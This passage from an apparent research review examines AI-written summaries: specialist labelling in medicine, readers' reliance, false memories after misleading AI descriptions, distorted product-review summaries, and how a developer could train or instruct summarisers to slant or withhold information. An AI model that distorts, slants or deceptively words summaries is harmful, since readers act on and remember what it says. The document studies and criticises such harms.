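*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) shows how much the choice between two summaries can depend on the question asked. A language model compared summaries by Llama and Med42, a model adapted for medicine, for 200 hospital admissions. When asked which summary left out less of the information supported by the record, it chose Med42's 98 times and Llama's 48 times, with 54 ties. When asked about overall clinical quality, it chose Med42's 86 times and Llama's 77 times, a difference that could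 be due to chance. It had a clear preference on both omissions and additions in 135 admissions. In 102 of these, it favoured one model on omissions and the other on additions, so a preference label would depend on which mattered more. The judge wasn't a clinician, so these counts can't show which model doctors would choose.

Summaries for patients have similar strengths and faults. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports high factual accuracy and little safety risk, but more variation in completeness. Most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations rather than inventions. Longer summaries were more complete and more helpful but no more faithful. Readability had little connection with clinical quality, so labellers without medical training would learn little about a summary's medical content from how well it reads.

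### Labels from specialists

If the standard doesn't carry over, developers can collect new labels from people who know the field. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what specialists look for and how long their judgements take. Ten specialists, with an average of nearly 22 years' medical experience, each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on a clinical question. Three models answered the same questions after searching a database of medical abstracts. The specialists then scored and ranked the summaries for five questions other than their own, without being told who had written them.

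| Average score out of 10 | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

None of Sonnet's scores differed significantly from the specialists', although the gap in usefulness came close (p = 0.057). The writers differed more on usefulness than on the other scores. GPT-4o scored above 8 on correctness, completeness and conciseness but only 6.6 on usefulness, so those three qualities don't seem to cover everything a specialist wants. The specialists commented that they valued details such as medication doses, the quality of the references, and signs of clinical experience. A labeller from outside the field would struggle to reward these consistently.

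The specialists ranked the human-written summary first in 26 of 50 cases. However, they correctly identified which of the four summaries was human-written in 32 cases, when guessing would give about 12. Some of them may therefore have favoured what they recognised as a colleague's work.

The evaluation took over 120 hours. Ranking four summaries settles six pairs, so 50 rankings give 300 comparisons:

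```
120 hours / 300 comparisons             = 24 minutes per comparison
64,832 comparisons × 24 minutes         ≈ 26,000 hours
 8,000 comparisons × 24 minutes         = 3,200 hours
```

Labelling a dataset as large as OpenAI's would take one specialist 13 years at 2,000 hours a year. Asking only which summary is better would be quicker, because these specialists also scored each summary and explained their scores. Developers could also manage with fewer labels. On Reddit posts, cutting the comparisons from 64,000 to 8,000 lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points, but nobody knows whether the drop would be similar in medicine.

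Crowd workers are cheaper, but Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that they are unsuitable for judging longer texts when the judgements may be subjective. The team reached this conclusion after spending almost £800 on having 496 hotel highlights checked.

Specialists' labels may also not be of much use outside their specialty. Lozano and colleagues chose a single field because they had earlier found low agreement among clinicians, which they thought might reflect differences between specialties. A hospital with 16 departments might need labels from several of them.

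The benefit of training on specialists' labels is still unknown. Lozano and colleagues compared finished models, as did Mehri and colleagues, so their results show what experts value but not how much a summariser would improve by learning from experts' choices. To measure that, a developer could train one copy of a summariser on general labels and another on specialists' labels, then have other specialists compare the summaries without knowing which copy produced them.

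Specialists can also influence summaries by refining the models' instructions, which takes far less of their time than labelling thousands of pairs. In the headache study, one specialist did this using three practice questions, and the refined instructions included a request for drug names, doses and how to take them. But the researchers didn't test the models without those instructions, so the gain from them is unknown too.

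### Languages other than English

There is little evidence about languages other than English. Mehri and colleagues note that most earlier evaluations of model-written clinical summaries used English. Their results suggest that GPT-4o can also summarise well in Dutch, since clinicians gave its Dutch summaries the same median total score as the physicians' summaries. Dutch is closely related to English and common on the web, so a model might do worse in a language with less text to learn from.

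The Dutch results don't show whether English preference labels set a suitable standard. OpenAI hasn't disclosed all the data used to train GPT-4o, which may include feedback in Dutch, and the hospital tool's instructions already described what a clinical summary should contain. A direct test would compare a summariser trained only on English labels with one trained on labels from speakers of the language being summarised.

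Even the length limit would need rethinking for other languages. Many language models split words in other languages into more tokens than English words, because their tokenisers were trained mainly on English. A 48-token summary would therefore hold less content, and labellers would be choosing between coverage and concision under a tighter limit than OpenAI's labellers had.

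## Readers who rely on summaries, and uses the labels do not cover

Most people read a summary so that they don't have to read the original, which makes errors harder for them to notice than for labellers, who are paid to read it. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared the risks of automatic summaries with those of self-driving cars. They thought an inaccurate summary of a news article does little harm and is "easy to notice", because anyone can check it against the article. This is reasonable as a comparison with driving, but it describes labellers better than readers. A reader who checks the article loses the time the summary should have saved, and may still miss the error, as labellers often do.

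### When skipping the source makes sense

Not checking is often the right choice. It depends on four quantities:

```
checking pays if   p · d · L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the summary is wrong about the point the reader cares about, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the time, money or effort that checking takes. Suppose a summary of a ten-minute video tutorial has a 20% chance of misdescribing what the video covers. The worst outcome is ten wasted minutes, so watching the video to check would save at most two minutes on average but would take ten.

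Suppose a summary of a tenancy agreement has a 2% chance of getting the notice period wrong, and the mistake would cost the tenant 100 hours' wages. Reading the agreement takes 40 minutes and would reveal the error nine times in ten. On average, checking saves the tenant the equivalent of 108 minutes' wages and takes 40 minutes. The tenant should therefore read the agreement, even though its summary is a tenth as likely to be wrong as the video's.

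A labeller's employer pays for c, and someone else bears L. A preference label therefore contains little information about how much an error would harm a reader.

Four situations are worth distinguishing:

- Justified reliance: a reader skips the source, and checking would have cost more than it saved.
- Misplaced reliance: a reader skips the source although checking would have paid, usually because they underestimate how common or costly errors are.
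- Use beyond what was tested: someone applies a summariser to texts or decisions for which nobody has measured its errors.
- Deliberate misuse: someone makes a summariser mislead its readers on purpose.

Relying on summaries looks justified in *Intelligent Semantic Matching (ISM) for Video Tutorial Search using Transformer Models* (2026). Participants watched or skimmed short videos and rated GPT-4's summaries of them highly for accuracy and completeness. The researchers concluded that users could tell from a summary whether a video was worth watching. But 22 of the 69 written responses mentioned missing points, details or explanations. These gaps matter little to someone who goes on to watch the video, but more to someone who skips a useful video because the summary left out the part they needed, and who will probably never find out.

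Readers can also check selectively. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that people outside the laboratory usually have several sources and can verify what matters to them. How often they do so is harder to establish. A 2025 Morning Consult survey, cited in Quan and Shen's *Soft Deception by Design* (2026), found that 58% of US adults said they refer to AI summaries when searching online. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see a summary are less likely to click on the links below it. But people have no reason to click if the summary has correctly answered their question, so fewer clicks could mean either justified or misplaced reliance.

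Readers have trouble telling which it is, because they learn nothing about p from errors they don't notice. Developers face the same problem if they use readers' ratings as preference labels. A thumbs-up from someone who hasn't read the article shows how convincing the summary looked, much like a label from someone who had no time to read the book.

### Remembering the summary instead of the source

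People who have seen the source for themselves might seem safe from a bad summary. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, a preprint from September 2026. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* describes the procedure:

1. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a "yield" (give way) sign.
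2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a description of the scene by ChatGPT, one sentence per page. Some of them read a version that named the wrong sign.
3. They then had to say which sign they had seen, going only by their memory of the video.

Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* describes an analysis of 328 people. Of those who read the accurate version, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

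A simple model gives an idea of how many people the text influenced. Suppose a share s of participants went by the text, and the rest ignored it and were right with probability a. Then

```
correct after the accurate text    =  s + (1 − s)·a  =  83.6%
correct after the misleading text  =      (1 − s)·a  =  44.8%
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s as about 39%, which makes a about 73%. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that more than half of the sample ended up with a false memory. That figure is too high, because only half of the participants read the misleading version, and 16% of those who read the accurate one also named the wrong sign. Some of the 39% may have forgotten the sign and taken the answer from the text, which isn't the same as having a correct memory replaced. The distinction matters to psychologists,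 but a witness signing a statement would make the same mistake either way.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human transcriber had. TecnoAndroid reports that, among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who thought the author was an AI were right, compared with 43.4% of those who thought it was a person. The difference wasn't significant, but with only about 82 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so the AI label might have helped by as much as 18 points or not at all.

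Because the researchers planted the wrong detail, the experiment shows what such a mistake can do once it is in a summary, but not how often summarisers make one. The source was also a video, which people can't easily reread. A Bloomberg column, republished in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *AI не просто лъже, но и ви кара да вярвате*, describes a related experiment with a written story. Misleading AI summaries and chatbots caused false memories there too, and people exposed to them also retained less of the true information.

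Sim and colleagues also examined descriptions that nobody had tampered with. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each described two versions of the video five times each. All 20 descriptions contained errors, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they left out 51.6% of the details that the researchers considered central. These errors probably have more to do with recognising events in a video than with summarising. The researchers had asked for at least 300 words, which take about 90 seconds to read, more than three times the length of the video. The results are therefore weak evidence about summaries of text, and they don't show whether preference labels contributed to the errors.

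### Buying after reading a summary

A summary can also change what people do. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) studied this with product reviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of them for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. The university describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%.

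Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had chosen cases in which the model had wrongly summarised a neutral or negative review as positive. The experiment therefore measures the effect of distorted summaries, which is worth measuring but differs from the effect of AI summaries in general. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the distorted version.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product. If so, the 52% is close to the half expected when neither option has an advantage, and doesn't mean that half of the participants wanted to buy something with a poor review. The reported chi-squared value of 78 is also impossible with only 70 single choices, so each participant must have made several. Choices by the same person aren't independent, so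 the result is less certain than the chi-squared test suggests. But the effect is large, and participants only stated their intentions, so the greater uncertainty is probably how far the effect would carry over to people spending their own money.

How often such distortions occur matters as much as their effects. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of every change for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table totals the changes.

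| Model | Neutral or negative review, positive summary | Any change for the better | Any change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 3.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 3.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

About one summary in 26 had the kind of distortion that the experiment tested. If such a summary raises purchases by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries is about 1.2 points, before counting the summaries that made a product sound worse. Three of the four models made products sound worse about as often as they made them sound better, and the fourth, Phi-3, made them sound worse more than twice as often as better. These figures don't support ScienceBlog's claim that the models tend to lean positive.

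Some of the changes may be GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. It agreed with the reviewers' own star ratings on 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it misjudged 8% of texts at random, it would find a change in about 15% of pairs even if every summary had kept the tone of its review. The total for three of the four models was 14.5% to 16%. Its mistakes probably aren't fully random, since it is likely to misjudge a review and its summary in the same way, but they could account for part of the total.

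A change of tone also isn't necessarily an error. In one of the published examples, a customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and is returning it. GPT-3.5's summary keeps the complaints, the return and the praise for the apps. The classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper would learn much the same from both.

Most of the models were small or old even in 2025. But the researchers also tested two newer ones, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which changed the tone of 27.8% and 26.5% of reviews, more than every model in the table except Phi-3. The problem is therefore not limited to older models.

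The study also produced a figure that the press has misreported. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* says that the chatbots "hallucinated 60% of the time" when users asked about the reviews. The questions were actually about news. Three small models saw descriptions of political events from after their training had ended, along with falsified versions, and had to say whether each was true. They had no article to consult. The earlier version of the paper gives each model's accuracy on the true descriptions, from which one can reproduce the published figure:

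```
average accuracy  =  (75% + 35% + 9%) / 3  =  39.67%
share wrong       =  100% − 39.67%         =  60.33%
```

The 60% is the share of true news items that the models rejected. Phi-3 raised it the most, because it called almost everything false, including 98% of the falsified items. The same calculation for news from 2016 to 2020, before the models' training ended, gives 55%, so most of the errors had little to do with how recent the events were. The figure does not measure how often a model invents something when it summarises a text it is given.

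### Police reports and shop pages

Companies and public bodies already use summarisers for purposes that the 2020 labels didn't cover. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) notes that police increasingly use generative AI to write incident reports, and that errors in these reports could harm legal proceedings. According to TecnoAndroid, some American police forces use generative AI to turn body-camera recordings into reports, and their guidelines nearly always require a person to check the result.

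One such report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the soundtrack of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Stiennon and colleagues had this kind of error in mind, since anyone can spot it without consulting the recording. If a report swaps a stop sign for a yield sign, a reader can't tell from the text alone.

The memory experiment suggests that even an officer who was present may come to remember the wrong sign after reading the draft first, and approve it in good faith. Watching the recording again would expose the mistake, and writing down the main facts before opening the draft might too. Both take time, which the software is meant to save. Eiger told The National that she was worried police departments might be using video summaries "without rigorous testing".

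Shopping sites present a different problem, because the reviews being summarised may be fake. Amazon has shown AI-generated summaries above its customer reviews since 2023, and *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that such summaries could amplify fake reviews. Fake reviews tend to be more positive than real ones, and they tend to praise general merits, so they resemble each other and a summariser that looks for common themes will pick up the ones they share.

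Suppose a product has 100 reviews. Ten are fake, and all ten say it is well made and easy to use. The 90 genuine reviews are divided evenly among 15 specific points, such as a stiff headband or an awkward charging port. Each of these points appears in only six reviews, so the most common theme comes entirely from the fakes. Amazon tries to filter out fake reviews before summarising, which would reduce the effect if the filter catches most of them.

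The summary in this example would be faithful, since the praise appears in its source. A labeller comparing two summaries of the 100 reviews would reasonably prefer the one that reported the most common theme. Preference labels record which summary of a given source is better, not whether readers should trust the source. This mattered less for Reddit posts, because a summary of one person's post is only meant to convey what that person wrote.

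### Paying labellers to reward slant

Training on preference labels teaches a summariser to produce whatever labellers reward, so someone who controls the labelling instructions can use this training to make summaries less honest. Stiennon and colleagues warned that people could use the techniques in their paper to train models that manipulate beliefs or make users dependent on the technology, and they saw few obvious solutions.

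A company could skew its summaries without asking labellers for anything false. Suppose a retailer tells its labellers to prefer the summary that is kinder to the product when two are equally good, and they do so in 60% of such comparisons. The kinder summary's lead is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the 2020 penalty setting, if the starting model wrote both summaries equally often, the ideal summariser would write the kinder one about 3,300 (1.5^20) times as often as the other. Each label would look defensible, and as with the housing company's labellers, neither agreement rates nor win rates would reveal the problem.

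An outsider would need a different kind of test to find the slant. Replacing the product's name with a competitor's in the same reviews, as Rickman did with Mr and Mrs Smith, would reveal favouritism towards one brand, but it would miss a summariser that is too favourable about everything the shop sells. Detecting that would require comparing the tone of many summaries with the tone of their sources.

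Selective emphasis can influence readers even if every statement is true. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or middle of the page that emphasised either the benefits or the harms of the topic. The summaries influenced what people thought about the issues. A search engine could produce either version from accurate sources, whether or not its developers intended to.

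Often the motive will be commercial. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes a field experiment on a video-sharing site that compared factual recaps with summaries that withheld key details to arouse curiosity. Leaving out the ending helps someone deciding whether a film sounds exciting, but when a reader wants to know how to stop a leak, a summary that withholds the answer serves the platform at the reader's expense. If the platform used clicks as its preference labels, training would favour withholding details wherever that attracted more clicks. Stiennon and colleagues gave a similar example in 2020 of YouTube recommendations that promoted click-bait because the system optimised a simple metric.

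People who want to mislead don't need preference labels. For *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers made a Gemini assistant deceptive by instructing it to give wrong but believable answers about videos. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that chatbots which slipped misinformation into a conversation produced significantly more false recollections than traditional written misinformation did. Training on slanted labels is slower and more expensive than writing an instruction, but it lets a dishonest developer build the slant into the model, where nobody who inspects the instructions will find it.

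### Offensive sources

A summariser can also cause harm by doing exactly what its labellers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models to summarise lightly moderated Reddit posts, and acknowledged that many of the posts contain offensive material or reflect harmful social biases. The models could therefore produce offensive or biased summaries.

Better labels wouldn't remove this problem, because faithfulness and inoffensiveness can conflict. Suppose a man complains about a colleague and blames her faults on her nationality. A summary that repeats this slur is faithful but offensive, while one reduced to "I don't get on with a colleague" is inoffensive but hides his prejudice, which might mislead someone deciding whether to help him. A moderator needs to know about the slur, but most other readers don't need its exact wording.

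Attribution can resolve part of the conflict. "The writer blames her nationality" is accurate and makes clear whose opinion it is. But the 2020 models learned from TL;DRs that people had written about their own lives, so they often wrote in the first person, as in "Going on my first ever date tomorrow". A summary in that style states the writer's prejudice without attributing it. This does little harm directly below the post, where readers can see who wrote it, but on a page that combines many posts, readers may take it for the site's own view.

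Generated text can also be biased when its source is inoffensive. *First Impressions* mentions work by Kelly and colleagues, who studied 10,000 AI-generated product descriptions on eBay and found gender bias, including stereotypes and assumptions that excluded some customers. These were sales descriptions, not summaries, but a shop might well generate both with the same model.

### Links and warnings

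A link to the source makes checking faster, though not by much if it leads to the top of a long document. A link to the exact passage is more useful. In the tenancy example, it might cut the checking time c from 40 minutes to one, and checking would then be worthwhile even if the summary had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong about the notice period. Such links work well for individual claims, but they don't help readers who never click, and they don't reveal omissions, because a summary that never mentions the notice period has no claim about it to link.

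Warnings take readers even less effort, but the evidence that they work is poor. In the memory experiment, telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) describes a similar result. False memories increased significantly among people who saw AI-edited images and videos, even though all of these were labelled as AI-edited.

One reason may be that people can learn from these labels how the material was made, but not what to doubt in it. If one summary in 20 contains an error that matters and all 20 carry the same warning, a reader has to check all of them to find it. People who see the warning every day will reasonably learn to ignore it. *Synthetic Human Memories* suggests more active measures, such as asking people to consider whether what they see is accurate, and cites research in which this made people less likely to share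 misinformation.

Marking individual sentences would direct readers' attention better. In Ding and colleagues' study, three quarters of the sentences that GPT-5 flagged were unfaithful, compared with about one in six of all the undisputed sentences, so a reader with time to check only three would usually find more errors by choosing flagged ones. But readers might put more trust in the errors that the checker missed, because those sentences would carry no flag.

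Instead of warning readers about distortion, a developer can instruct the summariser to avoid it. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing distortion, and none worked for every model and every problem. One was an instruction to be unbiased, cover every part of the text and preserve its tone. When Llama 3 summarised Amazon reviews, this instruction slightly raised the share of summaries whose tone differed from the review's, from 14.5% to 15.2%. The share that resembled the first third of the review clearly more than the middle rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. On news interviews, the instruction slightly reduced changes of tone, from 21.9% to 21.0%.

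### Stated uses and tests with readers

Stiennon and colleagues released their smaller models with a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it may fail. They also recommended studying the potential harms thoroughly before anyone used the models in products for the public. A model card can prevent some misuse, such as a company using a summariser trained on Reddit posts to summarise care records, but only if the company reads the card and has a reason to comply. The care manager who reads the resulting summary will probably never see the card.

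Testing before release offers readers more protection, provided it measures what they do with a summary and not only whether they like it. In the simplest version, one group reads the source, another reads the summary, and the testers compare their decisions. This would measure the combined effect of errors, omissions and slant, including any that labellers had overlooked. Nobody would have to decide in advance how to weigh coverage against concision.

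The difficulty is that serious distortions may be rare. If the San Diego researchers had used a random sample of summaries and the true average effect had been 1.2 points, they would have needed about 27,000 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing distorted summaries separately is far more practical:

```
average effect  =  share of summaries distorted  ×  effect of a distorted summary
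```

A developer can estimate the share of summaries that are distorted by having people check a random sample against the sources, and estimate their effect by showing some of them to readers. The San Diego experiment provides the second estimate for one kind of distortion. The developer shouldn't report only the average, though, because an error that costs a few shoppers the price of a headlamp could be as frequent as one that leads a court to blame the wrong driver.

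A developer also has to know which decisions to test. A hospital can specify that doctors will use a discharge summary to plan follow-up care, and the developer can recruit doctors to do that. The maker of a general assistant can't list everything people will use its summaries for, so it can test only common or dangerous cases before release. For the rest, it would have to sample summaries in use, with users' permission, and pay people to compare them with the sources.
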